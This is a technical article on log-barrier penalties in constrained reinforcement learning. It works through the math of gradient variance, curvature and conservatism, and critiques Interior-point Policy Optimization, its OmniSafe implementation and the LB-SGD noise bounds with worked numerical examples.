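# Barrier-function penalties in constrained reinforcement learning: gradient variance, training stability and conservatism

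## Constrained reinforcement learning and the log barrier

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which gives a probability to every available action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones, and training searches for the θ that maximizes the expected return R(θ).

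Policy gradient methods search by climbing. They let the agent act for a batch of runs, estimate from those runs the direction in which R(θ) rises fastest, and move θ a little way in that direction. The estimate rests on the formula

∇R(θ) = E[ ∇log π(action | state) · A ],

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Since E is an average over all possible runs and a batch holds only some of them, the estimate is noisy. The step size, also called the learning rate, sets how far θ moves each time.

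Reward alone is often a poor statement of what the designer of a system is after. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, give the example of a cellular network, whose operator wants to transmit as much data as possible while its users need the average delay to stay under some bound. The operator could subtract delay from the reward, but would then have to decide how much data a millisecond is worth, when all anyone really knows is the bound. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, here the delay, and the task is to

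maximise R(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d,

where C(θ) is the policy's expected cost and d is the cost limit. The constraint applies to an expectation. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, a policy that averages 45 is acceptable even if some users on some evenings wait for 80. A rule that must hold at every single step, such as a bound on how far a robot arm may twist, is a stricter kind of constraint.

### Slack, the barrier and two alternatives

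The slack is the room that remains under the limit, s(θ) = d − C(θ), so the policy that averages 45 milliseconds has a slack of 5. A log barrier adds the logarithm of the slack to the objective:

B(θ) = R(θ) + η·log s(θ).

The barrier weight η is a positive number that the designer chooses. As the slack shrinks towards zero its logarithm falls without bound, and no finite reward can make up for that. The gradient follows from the chain rule. The gradient of log s is ∇s/s, and ∇s equals −∇C because d is a constant, so

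∇B(θ) = ∇R(θ) − (η/s)·∇C(θ).

A barrier method therefore follows the reward gradient minus η/s times the cost gradient, where s is the slack. The effective multiplier, η/s, is ten times as large at a slack of 0.5 milliseconds as at 5 milliseconds. Because the logarithm is undefined at zero or below, the method must either start from a policy inside the limit or use a separate rule for policies outside it.

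The Lagrangian method also subtracts a multiple of the cost gradient, but it learns the multiple during training. It maximises R(θ) − λ·(C(θ) − d) over θ, and after each batch it raises the multiplier λ if the measured cost exceeded d and lowers it otherwise, never below zero. It can start from an unsafe policy, and if it converges, it converges to the constrained optimum with no offset. However, λ grows only after violations. Liu and colleagues object that policies do not consistently satisfy the constraint during training, and that the outcome depends on the initial multiplier and the learning rate. On Point Gather, a simulated task in which an agent collects apples and avoids bombs, training changed noticeably when they varied the initial multiplier between 0.01 and 0.1 and the learning rate between 0.01 and 0.001. They were arguing for a rival method, so the size of the difference should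 be treated with caution.

An exact penalty changes the objective only when the constraint is violated: maximise R(θ) − w·max(0, C(θ) − d). Under the usual regularity conditions, a finite weight w is enough to leave the constrained optimum unchanged. Close to that optimum, one extra unit of cost adds about λ units of reward, where λ is now the correct multiplier for the problem, so if w is above λ, exceeding the limit lowers the penalised objective. The drawback is that the penalty's gradient is zero up to the limit and then jumps to w·∇C, so a training run with finite steps gets no signal of the limit until it crosses it, and afterwards tends to move back and forth across it.

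### One parameter, worked in full

Take a policy with a single parameter θ, let its expected return and its expected cost both equal θ, and set the limit to 1. The task is to maximise θ subject to θ ≤ 1, and the answer is obviously 1. The slack is 1 − θ, and the barrier objective and its slope are

B(θ) = θ + η·log(1 − θ), B′(θ) = 1 − η/(1 − θ).

The slope is zero where 1 − θ = η, so the barrier optimum is θ = 1 − η. The slack there is η, and since the return equals θ, the lost reward is also η.

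The curvature (the size of the second derivative) is η/(1 − θ)², which equals 1/η at the optimum. If θ differs from the optimum by a small amount e, the slope is about −e/η, so one step of plain gradient ascent with step size α changes the error from e to about (1 − α/η)·e. The error shrinks only if 1 − α/η is between −1 and 1, which requires α < 2η.

| Barrier weight η | Optimal θ | Slack, and reward lost | Curvature at the optimum | Step size must stay below |
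|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues write the weight as 1/t and plot two barrier curves, one with t = 20 (a weight of 0.05) and one with t = 50 (a weight of 0.02).

With a step size of 0.05 and η = 0.05, a run that starts at θ = 0.93 reaches 0.944 after one step and 0.949 after two, by which point it has nearly converged. With η = 0.02, the same step size fails. A run that starts at 0.97 goes to 0.987, back to 0.962, up to 0.986, and keeps jumping between roughly 0.96 and 0.99 without settling at 0.98. A step size of 0.1 is worse. With η still at 0.02, a single step from θ = 0.95 lands on 1.01, outside the limit, where the barrier is undefined. In this example, a step from a safe θ can cross the limit if the step size is above 4η, but not if it is below. All of these gradients are exact,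 so noise does not cause the failures.

### Other multipliers, and why slack can mislead

In the example, one extra unit of permitted cost is worth one unit of reward. In general it is worth λ, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. At the constrained optimum ∇R = λ·∇C, and at the barrier optimum ∇R = (η/s)·∇C. When η is small, the barrier's multiplier η/s roughly equals λ, so the slack s at the barrier optimum is about η/λ. In their survey *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002) note that slack times the barrier's multiplier equals the barrier weight (their μ) at every barrier optimum. They also prove that, under regularity conditions, the barrier's multiplier tends to a correct multiplier for the original problem as the weight goes to zero.

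If the return in the example is λθ instead of θ, the slack becomes η/λ, the lost reward is still η, the curvature becomes λ²/η and the ceiling on the step size falls to 2η/λ². With λ = 2 and η = 0.05, the slack halves to 0.025 and the curvature quadruples to 80. η is therefore in units of reward. Doubling every reward in a task leaves the best policy unchanged, but with η fixed, the barrier behaves like a steeper one. A value of η from one experiment is hard to interpret in another without knowing the scale of the returns.

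A loss proportional to η also occurs outside toy problems. Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, applied a log barrier to the linear-programming form of an ordinary Markov decision problem and proved that the resulting policy loses at most a constant times η in return. They also proved that the error in the estimated action values exceeds another constant times η, so some error remains at any positive η. Their constraints are consistency conditions on those values rather than cost limits, so the result is only an analogy for a CMDP.

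The rule η/λ for the slack breaks down when λ is zero. Forsgren and colleagues illustrate this by minimising ½x² subject to x ≥ 0, where the unconstrained optimum lies exactly on the limit. The barrier solution is x = √η. At η = 0.05 the slack is about 0.22, more than four times the slack in the first example, but the original objective is only 0.025 above its minimum. The curvature of the barrier objective at the solution is 2 for every η.

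Unused cost budget is therefore weak evidence of conservatism, if conservatism means losing reward by staying further from the limit than the constraint requires. For example, when Liu and colleagues loosened the limit on Point Gather to an average of one bomb per run, their barrier policy averaged about 0.25 bombs, leaving three quarters of the budget unused, yet its return almost matched that of the same algorithm with no constraint. This is presumably because hitting more bombs does not bring more apples.

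### Steep barriers and heavy barriers

A small η gives a steep barrier, which is almost flat inside the safe region and rises sharply at the limit. Its high curvature requires small steps. A large η gives a heavy barrier, which loses reward by pushing the policy away from the limit even from far inside the safe region. These faults call for opposite changes to η, so it is unhelpful to attribute both to a barrier that is "too strong", as many accounts do. Someone who blames an unstable run on a barrier that is too strong and lowers η will increase the curvature at the optimum. Liu and colleagues report the trade-off in actual training, where a smaller η led to higher return and higher cost but slower convergence.

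At any given slack s, a barrier with a smaller η has lower curvature. The curvature is η/s², so at a slack of 0.05 it is 20 for η = 0.05 and 8 for η = 0.02. But lowering η also moves the optimum closer to the limit, which raises the curvature there by more than the smaller η reduces it. A barrier with a large η can also cause large swings in the policy if the policy strays much closer to the limit than the barrier optimum. At a slack of 0.001, the slope in the example is −19 for η = 0.02 and −49 for η = 0.05.

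With more than one parameter, a steep barrier is a bigger problem than the table suggests. Forsgren and colleagues show that near the solution the barrier's curvature grows like 1/η in as many directions as there are active constraints (those that hold with equality at the solution) and stays moderate in the remaining directions, which run along the limit. Plain gradient ascent uses one step size for all directions, and the highest curvature limits it, so a steep barrier can also slow learning that has nothing to do with safety. If the curvature along the limit is 1, a step size of 0.04 removes only 4 per cent of the remaining error in those directions per step, whereas a step size of 1 would remove all of it in one step.

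### Four reasons for staying short of the limit

A policy may stop well inside the limit because the optimum has shifted, even if the barrier is not heavy. In that case, training has converged to the maximum of B, which lies at a slack of about η/λ, and only a smaller η will move it.

Small steps near the limit can also make a policy look conservative if training ends early. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the learner must not violate a constraint even while learning. Its method limits each step to at most half of the remaining slack s, and shortens the step further as the barrier's curvature, which includes a term in η/s², increases. Under the halving rule alone, going from a slack of 1 to a slack of 0.02 takes at least six steps, however large the gradient. When small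 steps are the cause, more training helps, but a smaller η may not.

Restricted exploration is harder to fix. The method of Usmanova and colleagues starts from a point known to be safe and takes measurements only at points that are safe with high probability. If unsafe policies lie between the starting point and a better policy, a learner that moves in small safe steps may never find the better one. For problems with several local optima, the method is therefore guaranteed to reach only an approximately stationary point, where no small permitted move brings much improvement, rather than the best safe policy.

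The remaining cause is a pessimistic estimate of the cost. An agent knows its slack only from samples, and noise in that estimate matters a great deal when the slack is a divisor. Usmanova and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin from the measured slack before they compute the step size. The margin grows with the noise and shrinks with more measurements. In their method it shortens the steps, but if an algorithm put the reduced slack into the barrier itself, the margin would also move the optimum. In the one-parameter example, a margin of 0.03 in the barrier with η = 0.02 gives the same final slack (0.05) and the same lost reward as η = 0.05 with no margin. The curvature is 50 with the margin and 20 without it, but the final policy's cost and return are the same. They therefore can't show whether the margin is responsible, in which case the remedy is more data.

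### Where the barrier comes from

The log barrier is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Forsgren and colleagues trace it to a method that Ragnar Frisch described in 1955, and credit Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick with most of the theory, which dates from the 1960s. Margaret Wright, who wrote her doctoral thesis on barrier methods in the 1970s, recalls in the Simons Foundation's *Margaret Wright* (2014) that the method fell out of favour as people worried about provable ill-conditioning, meaning the widening gap between the sharp and the moderate curvatures. Wright writes in *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (2005) that almost everyone regarded the subject as closed by the early 1980s. Interest revived in 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar announced a fast new method for linear programming. A year later, researchers established a formal connection between his method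 and the classical barrier.

Interior-point optimisation deals with both faults of the barrier. It maximises B for a large η, then repeatedly lowers η and maximises again from the point just found. The successive optima lie on a curve, the central path, which leads to the constrained optimum, so the reward lost to the barrier shrinks with each stage. Within a stage, the classical method takes second-order (Newton) steps, which divide the slope by the curvature. In the one-parameter example, a Newton step changes the slack from η(1 + e) to η(1 − e²). For every η, an error of 10 per cent therefore falls to 1 per cent after one step and 0.01 per cent after two.

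Reducing the barrier weight η too quickly can make Newton's method overshoot the constraint. If η drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at once, the first full Newton step from the old optimum lands on θ = 1.025, beyond the limit. Forsgren and colleagues show that this is typical once the weight falls by more than a factor of about two, and they consider it the real defect of the classical method. The ill-conditioning that had discouraged people from using the method turns out to be mostly harmless, because the rounding errors fall almost entirely in directions where they do little damage. Practical programs shorten the step or use "primal-dual" variants, which update the multipliers alongside the parameters.

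First-order policy training usually omits both the stages and the second-order steps. Newton's method would need second derivatives of the expected return and cost with respect to every pair of network parameters, all estimated from noisy runs. A few recent algorithms do follow the central path with a policy. Liu and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, with one fixed η for the whole run and a first-order optimiser such as Adam. The value of η then determines both how much reward the policy gives up and how small its steps near the limit have to be.

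## Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) and its single barrier weight

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds a log barrier for each constraint to the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. Liu and colleagues kept one η for the whole run.

PPO uses every batch of runs for several gradient steps. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that collected the data, so PPO tracks the ratio r between the probability that the new policy gives to an action and the probability that the old policy gave it. It maximises

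L(θ) = E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ],

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2. If an action turned out better than average, making it more likely raises L until the action is 20 per cent more likely than under the old policy, and then the gain stops. For an action that turned out worse than average, the gain stops once the action is 20 per cent less likely. The advantages are only reliable for policies close to the old one, so PPO removes the incentive to go further.

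With m constraints, IPO maximises

L(θ) + η·log s₁(θ) + … + η·log sₘ(θ),

where sᵢ is the slack of constraint i and all constraints share the same η (1/t in the paper). Training repeats a short loop. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories, the program computes the advantages and the average cost for each constraint, and a first-order optimiser moves θ along the gradient of the sum. There is no multiplier to learn and no second-order computation, which makes IPO easy to add to existing PPO code.

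IPO applies PPO's clip, which discourages the policy from moving far from the old one, only to the reward term. The barrier terms sit outside the clip, so when the slack s is small and η/s is large, nothing in the objective limits how far the barrier's gradient can move the policy in one update. Liu and colleagues' statement that IPO inherits PPO's trust region is therefore true only of the reward term.

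A year before IPO, Zeng and Zhang (2018), in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, replaced PPO's clip with a log barrier that limits the distance between the old and the new policy. Their tasks had no safety cost. They measured the distance by the squared difference between the square roots of the two action probabilities, set its limit to 0.5 and fixed the barrier weight at 1. On 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, their variant beat PPO on 34 by the average reward of the last 100 episodes, and on 27 by the average over all of training. They warned that the optimum becomes harder to find as the weight falls, and advised against making the weight as small as possible. Unlike in IPO, each update always starts well inside the limit, because it starts from the old policy, at distance zero.

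### The m/t bound and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the barrier can cost. Let θ* be the point where IPO's objective is highest. The gradient there is zero, so ∇L equals the sum of the cost gradients, each multiplied by its effective multiplier η/sᵢ. The proof freezes these multipliers at their values at θ*, calls them λᵢ, and turns to the Lagrangian

L(θ) + λ₁·s₁(θ) + … + λₘ·sₘ(θ).

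The Lagrangian's gradient at θ* is also zero, and the next step in the proof is that θ* therefore maximises the Lagrangian. At θ*, each term λᵢ·sᵢ is (η/sᵢ)·sᵢ = η, so the maximum is L(θ*) + mη. Any policy that respects the limits has slacks of zero or more, so its L is no higher than its Lagrangian, which is no higher than L(θ*) + mη. The best permitted policy's L therefore exceeds L(θ*) by at most mη, or m/t.

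The loss in the previous section's one-parameter example was exactly η, so no tighter bound is possible in general. The theorem's wording is slightly off, because it compares the constrained optimum with IPO's whole objective, including the barrier terms, while the proof covers only L. In the example with η = 0.05, the whole objective peaks at about 0.80, which is 0.2 below the optimum.

The weak step is the claim that θ* maximises the Lagrangian because the gradient is zero there. This follows if the Lagrangian is concave in θ. For a neural network it generally isn't, and a zero gradient may occur at a local maximum or a saddle point. If training settles on a safe but mediocre policy when a much better safe policy exists, the loss is the difference in their returns, and no choice of t makes the bound true.

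The proof's bound can fail even with a perfect optimiser. Suppose the network can express only two policies. Policy A has a return of 1 and a slack of 1, and policy B has a return of 1.2 and a slack of 0.001. Both satisfy the constraint, so B is the better policy. With η = 0.05, the barrier objective is 1 for A and 1.2 + 0.05·log(0.001), about 0.85, for B. The barrier's optimum is therefore A, at a loss of 0.2, four times the bound. If the agent could also choose between A and B at random before each run, with any weighting, the barrier's optimum would be to pick B about 75 per cent of the time. The expected return would be 1.15 and the loss just under 0.05, which is within the bound. The excess loss thus comes from what the network can represent and how training searches it, and the bound does not indicate how large that loss can be.

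Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, similarly note that, without further assumptions, the standard non-convex analysis of log-barrier policy gradients in general leads only to approximately stationary points. To prove that the final policy is near-optimal, they assume the policy class has properties under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value, and their guarantee still includes an error term for what the class cannot represent. They cite IPO for its experimental success and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proven tight convergence guarantees for the log-barrier method in a CMDP.

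L is an average of advantages relative to the policy that collected the latest batch, so it is about zero for that policy, and the baseline resets with each batch. The theorem therefore bounds the loss in one batch's surrogate problem, not the loss in true return at the end of training. L is also on a different scale from return. By a standard identity, which *CSPO* (2026) restates, the change in discounted return is the average advantage of the new policy's actions divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.05 in average advantage is a shortfall of 5 in return.

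So m/t is best treated as a rule of thumb. It gives the right order of magnitude when the problem is close to concave, and it correctly predicts that adding constraints or lowering t widens the gap from the optimal return.

### Ten seeds on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated control tasks and a grid world. Some experiments limited the discounted total cost of a run, and others limited the average cost per step.

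| Task | Reward | Cost | Limit on discounted total | Limit on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | Collecting 2 apples | Hitting any of 8 bombs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | Running counter-clockwise along a circle | Leaving a safe region smaller than the circle | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Running | Exceeding a speed of 1 | 50 | not tested |
| Mars-Rover | Reaching the far corner in few steps | Falling into a hole | not tested | 0.01 |

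The IPO paper compares the method with two baselines. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) approximates reward and cost near the current policy and takes the best step whose predicted cost stays within the limit. It builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that requires more computation. The other baseline, Primal-Dual Optimization (PDO), is a Lagrangian method that uses the same clipped PPO objective as IPO. The paper plots averages over ten runs of each experiment, each with a different random seed.

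With limits on the discounted total cost, IPO ended with higher reward and lower cost than CPO on all three control tasks, although CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather but varied much more during training. On HalfCheetah-Safe, PDO stayed below the limit but earned the lowest reward of all the methods, and on Point-Circle it did worst overall. CPO cannot handle limits on the average cost, so IPO was compared only with PDO under those limits. PDO sometimes converged to a policy that violated the limit, while IPO satisfied it on every task.

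Liu and colleagues ran a grid search over PDO's initial multiplier and learning rate, yet they attribute its poor result on Point-Circle to a bad initialisation, with both set to 0.01. This supports their claim that PDO is hard to tune, but a badly tuned run is poor evidence of what a Lagrangian method can do. In the comparison with CPO, some of the gap may come from the optimisers, since CPO uses TRPO and IPO uses PPO. An average over ten seeds can also lie below the limit while several runs lie above it, which matters a great deal to anyone who intends to deploy the policy from a single run.

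Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments on Point-Gather. In one, they added random noise to the outcome of the agent's actions, with variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and report that IPO still reached a satisfactory policy at 0.5. In the other, the agent had to avoid mines as well as bombs, with a separate limit for each. IPO met both limits in all three versions, including one with eight bombs, eight mines and limits of 0.1. Two constraints is not many, and the paper does not test a shared η on costs that differ widely in scale. If a cost can't be negative, the slack can never exceed the limit d, so the effective multiplier is never below η/d. That minimum is 10η for a limit of 0.1 and 0.02η for a limit of 50, so a single η could penalize one constraint heavily and have almost no effect on another.

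### Searching for t

Because reward and cost both rose with t, Liu and colleagues propose choosing t by binary search. They start with a large value N, train, and halve the range of candidates according to whether the resulting policy satisfies the constraint, which takes at most on the order of log N rounds. They report that in practice they start from the largest discounted return in the task and need only a few rounds, and that the same t then works for different constraint limits.

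Theory supports this link between t, reward and cost up to a point. Let η₁ be smaller than η₂, and let R₁, R₂, s₁ and s₂ now be the returns and slacks at the two barrier optima of a task with one constraint. Each optimum is best for its own weight:

R₁ + η₁·log s₁ ≥ R₂ + η₁·log s₂,

R₂ + η₂·log s₂ ≥ R₁ + η₂·log s₁.

Adding the two lines gives (η₂ − η₁)·(log s₂ − log s₁) ≥ 0, so the larger weight leaves at least as much slack. The first line then implies that the return under the larger weight is no higher. The argument doesn't require concavity, but both runs must reach the true optimum. With several constraints, the slack result holds only for the sum of the logarithms of the slacks, so one of the costs may well fall as t rises.

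In theory, there is no need to search for a feasible t, because every barrier optimum lies strictly inside the limit, whatever t is. If a run with a large t ends in violation, training has failed to find or hold the optimum, presumably because the optimum is so close to the limit that ordinary steps and sampling errors carry the policy across. The search therefore finds the largest t that works with a particular learning rate, batch size and training length, and changing any of these may change the result.

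Searching for t between 1 and 1,000 also takes about ten full training runs, or a hundred if every candidate gets ten seeds. Since the search starts with t too large, the early candidates are most likely to violate the limit. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real machine.

The suggested starting value scales the wrong way with reward. η is in units of reward, so it should grow in proportion to the rewards, but setting t to the largest return makes it shrink. With a largest return of 2, η starts at 0.5 and the bound for one constraint is 25 per cent of that return. With a largest return of 20, η starts at 0.05 and the bound is 0.25 per cent. This matters little if the value is only the first guess in a search, but someone who skips the search may get a heavy barrier on a task with small rewards and a very steep one on a task with large rewards.

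### Point-Gather with the limit at 1

Under the looser limit of one bomb per run, IPO settled near 0.25 bombs and CPO near 1. Each earned almost as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart, which for CPO is TRPO. The untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs, so the number of bombs hit fell during training with IPO and rose with CPO.

IPO's objective explains why its agent keeps avoiding bombs even well below the limit. At 0.25 bombs the slack is 0.75 and the effective multiplier is η/0.75, so the barrier still favours avoiding a bomb whenever that reduces reward by less than about 1.3η. With η = 0.05, this threshold is 0.07 per bomb, a small incentive that is enough if dodging bombs hardly interferes with collecting apples. CPO has no such incentive and follows the reward as long as the predicted cost stays under the limit. A simple explanation for its higher cost is that an agent that moves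 about more in search of apples also runs into more bombs, and CPO intervenes only at 1. This is simpler than Liu and colleagues' description of CPO as making an effort to push its cost up to the limit.

Most people would prefer IPO's policy to CPO's, even though 0.25 and 1 are equally acceptable under the CMDP as stated. The same incentive would presumably reduce reward more on Point-Circle, where the rewarded circle is partly outside the safe region and each unit of unused cost probably lowers the reward.

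### When the first policy breaks the limit

A more serious problem is that the figure of 0.8 bombs for an untrained policy, though within a limit of 1, exceeds the limit of 0.1 used in the main Point-Gather experiment. Unless Liu and colleagues initialised the network differently there, training began at a slack of about −0.7, where the logarithm is undefined. Their pseudocode has no rule for this case.

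If the slack is negative, using the gradient formula would increase the constraint violation. The effective multiplier η/s would be negative, so the method would add a multiple of the cost gradient instead of subtracting it. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.02, the effective multiplier at θ = 1.01 is −2 and the slope is 1 + 2 = 3, so the update would move θ further past the limit.

Starting with a safe policy does not remove the problem. IPO's barrier keeps the policy from crossing the limit only if steps are infinitely small and gradients are exact, although *CSPO* describes it as preventing such crossings. A safe policy can also appear unsafe. Suppose a rover falls into a hole on 0.5 per cent of its trips and the limit is 1 per cent. A batch of 100 trips has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one fall, and a single fall reduces the measured slack to zero.

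Classical optimisation handles an unsafe start by first solving a preliminary problem, known as Phase I. A Haverford College thesis, *Convex Optimization, Newton's Method and Interior Point Method* (2020), gives the standard version. It adds a variable that every constraint function must stay below, starts that variable high enough to meet this requirement, and then minimises it. If the minimum is below zero, the corresponding point strictly satisfies every constraint and the barrier method can start there. If not, no such point exists. A policy could similarly be trained on cost alone until the slack is positive. CPO has a similar rule. When it can find no permitted step, it takes one that only reduces cost.

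Researchers who adopted IPO for legged robots had to add mechanisms to deal with constraint violations. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) adapts the limits during training for policies that start outside them. It also replaces PPO with TRPO, whose line search can check each proposed step against the constraints before accepting it. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) replaces the logarithm with a quadratic curve beyond the limit, so that a gradient exists everywhere. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (September 2026) cites the need for such extra mechanisms as a reason to avoid the pure log barrier.

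### IPO in the OmniSafe library

Many people who run IPO today are likely to use a public implementation. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has one that fills the gap in the pseudocode with two lines. After each batch it takes the average cost per episode and computes

p = κ / (d − average cost + 10⁻⁸),

where κ plays the role of η and p is the effective multiplier. If p is negative or exceeds a maximum, `penalty_max`, the code sets p to that maximum. It then replaces the advantage in PPO's objective with

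(reward advantage − p · cost advantage) / (1 + p).

The code uses the multiplier that a logarithm would produce, without computing the logarithm itself. The library's documentation, *Penalty Function Algorithms*, gives a slightly different loss, with κ times the cost divided by the slack. Fully differentiating that expression would give a multiplier of κ·d/s², which grows much faster than κ/s near the limit. The code avoids this by treating p as a constant during the update.

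The cap turns the log barrier into a linear penalty near the limit. Once the slack falls below κ/`penalty_max`, the multiplier stops growing and keeps the same value at zero slack and for a violation of any size. With κ = 0.05 and a maximum of 10, for example, the change happens at a slack of 0.005. Training can therefore start from an unsafe policy and continue when a batch shows a violation by chance.

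Dividing by 1 + p limits the size of the update. At p = 9 the reward advantage has a weight of 0.1 and the cost advantage a weight of 0.9, so near the limit the reward term shrinks instead of the cost term becoming very large. *CSPO* describes the same rescaling in a Lagrangian method. The rescaling does not move the optimum, but it gives limited help with a steep barrier. In the one-parameter example the slope becomes (1 − p)/(1 + p), which lies between −1 and 1 for any positive p. But the curvature at the optimum only halves, from 1/η to 1/(2η), so steps still have to shrink in proportion to η.

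The way the code builds the advantage leads to two other differences from the paper. First, PPO's clip now applies to the cost as well as the reward. Second, p stays fixed through all the gradient steps on a batch. If those steps bring the policy closer to the limit, the multiplier does not rise until the next batch, and the policy may have crossed the limit by then.

The cap also brings back a weakness of the exact penalty. If the correct multiplier λ for a task is above `penalty_max`, the policy gains more return from breaking the limit than it loses to the penalty. In the one-parameter example with a return of 2θ, λ = 2. If the maximum is 1, the slope beyond the limit is positive, (2 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and θ keeps rising however large the violation becomes. A Lagrangian method would keep raising its multiplier after every batch, but the capped multiplier cannot exceed `penalty_max`. Persistent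 violations by OmniSafe's IPO may therefore mean only that `penalty_max` is too low for the task.

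## Safe stochastic gradient descent on a log barrier (LB-SGD): why gradient noise grows near the limit

Computing a log-barrier gradient requires the slack, which in reinforcement learning is estimated from a batch of runs. IPO uses this estimate as if it were exact. LB-SGD (Usmanova and colleagues) sets its step size according to how wrong the estimate could be, and its proofs show in detail why barrier gradients become noisy near a limit. The proofs apply to safe optimisation from noisy measurements in general, including training a policy in a CMDP.

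### Dividing by an estimated slack

In each iteration, LB-SGD averages n measurements taken at the current θ. With one constraint, this gives estimates of the reward gradient, the cost gradient (Ĝ) and the slack (ŝ). The method then subtracts (η/ŝ)·Ĝ from the estimated reward gradient.

Even if Ĝ and ŝ are both correct on average, their ratio generally isn't. Suppose the true slack is 5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 9. Then 1/ŝ is either 1 or 0.11, which averages 0.56, while the correct value is 0.2. Underestimating the slack raises the effective multiplier much more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so noise in the slack estimate makes the barrier too strong on average.

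The ratio can also be heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If ŝ is normally distributed, it can land arbitrarily close to zero, and the mean of 1/ŝ does not exist.

The error in the ratio has two parts:

Ĝ/ŝ − ∇C/s = (Ĝ − ∇C)/ŝ + ∇C·(s − ŝ)/(s·ŝ).

The barrier thus multiplies an error in the cost gradient by η/ŝ, and an error in the slack by η/(s·ŝ) times the cost gradient. Let σ_R, σ_G and σ be the noise levels of the averaged reward gradient, cost gradient and slack, and let L be an upper bound on the length of the cost gradient. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the whole barrier gradient is at most

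q·[ σ_R + (η/ŝ)·σ_G + ηLσ/(s·ŝ) ], where q = √ln(1/δ).

With one constraint and unbiased gradient estimates, halving the slack doubles the error that noise in the cost gradient adds to the barrier gradient, and quadruples the error from noise in the slack estimate.

They also bound the bias by ηLσ/s². With η = 0.01, L = 1 and σ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0004 at a slack of 0.5 and 0.04 at a slack of 0.05. The barrier contributes at most ηL/s to the gradient, which is 0.02 at the larger slack and 0.2 at the smaller. The bound on the bias therefore grows from 2 to 20 per cent of the barrier's maximum contribution.

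The expression ηLσ/s² approximates the typical random error better than the bias. When the noise is small, the mean of 1/ŝ exceeds 1/s by only about σ²/s³. If Ĝ and ŝ are independent, the bias at a slack of 0.05 is then about 0.008, a fifth of the bound. When the noise is large, the bound may not hold, because the last line of its proof replaces the estimated slack with the true one, which is reasonable only if σ is much smaller than s.

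### Noise in the one-parameter example

In the one-parameter example, the return and the cost both equal θ, the limit is 1, and the slack at the barrier optimum is η. Suppose the agent measures the slack s with a standard error of 0.01 and knows everything else exactly. The typical error in the barrier's slope is then about 0.01·η/s².

| Barrier weight η | Error in the slope at a slack of 0.05 | Slack at the barrier's own optimum | Error in the slope there |
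|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

At any fixed slack, a larger η makes the gradient estimate noisier, because η multiplies the error. At each barrier's own optimum, however, the typical error is 0.01/η, so the smallest η gives the noisiest estimate. With η = 0.02, that error is half as large as the slope of the return. A policy that has nearly converged stays close to the barrier optimum, so lowering η usually makes the later part of training noisier.

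Making the step size proportional to η, as the barrier's curvature requires anyway, does not solve this problem. With a step size of η, which is half the largest stable value, a slope error of 0.01/η moves θ by 0.01 regardless of η. That is a fifth of the slack when η = 0.05 and half of it when η = 0.02. To keep this fraction from growing as η falls, the agent has to reduce its step size faster than η or measure the slack more accurately.

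### Twenty episodes or five hundred

The noise levels in these examples are small for reinforcement learning. In an illustrative task, the cost limit is 25 per episode and the policy's expected cost is 20, so the true slack is 5. The cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, as may happen when most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones.

The average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 30/√20, or 6.7, which is larger than the slack. Under a normal approximation, about 23 per cent of batches have an average cost of 25 or more, so the measured slack is zero or negative even though the policy is safe. In about another 5 per cent, the measured slack is positive but below 1, which makes the effective multiplier at least five times too large. With 500 episodes, the standard error falls to 1.3, and only about one batch in 10,000 has no measured slack.

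An error in the slack is worse for training than the same amount of noise in the cost gradient. Errors in the cost gradient vary between parameters and partly cancel over many states and actions. The slack is a single number that divides every component of the cost gradient, so its error cannot cancel within a batch. If the true slack is 5 but the measured slack is 1, the update gives cost five times its proper weight everywhere, even in states far from danger. If the next batch gives a slack of 10, cost gets half its proper weight. Taking several gradient steps on one batch repeats the same error each time.

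The two errors are also often correlated, because both estimates come from the same episodes. A batch with a few very high-cost episodes tends to give a large estimated cost gradient and a small estimated slack, both of which make the ratio too large.

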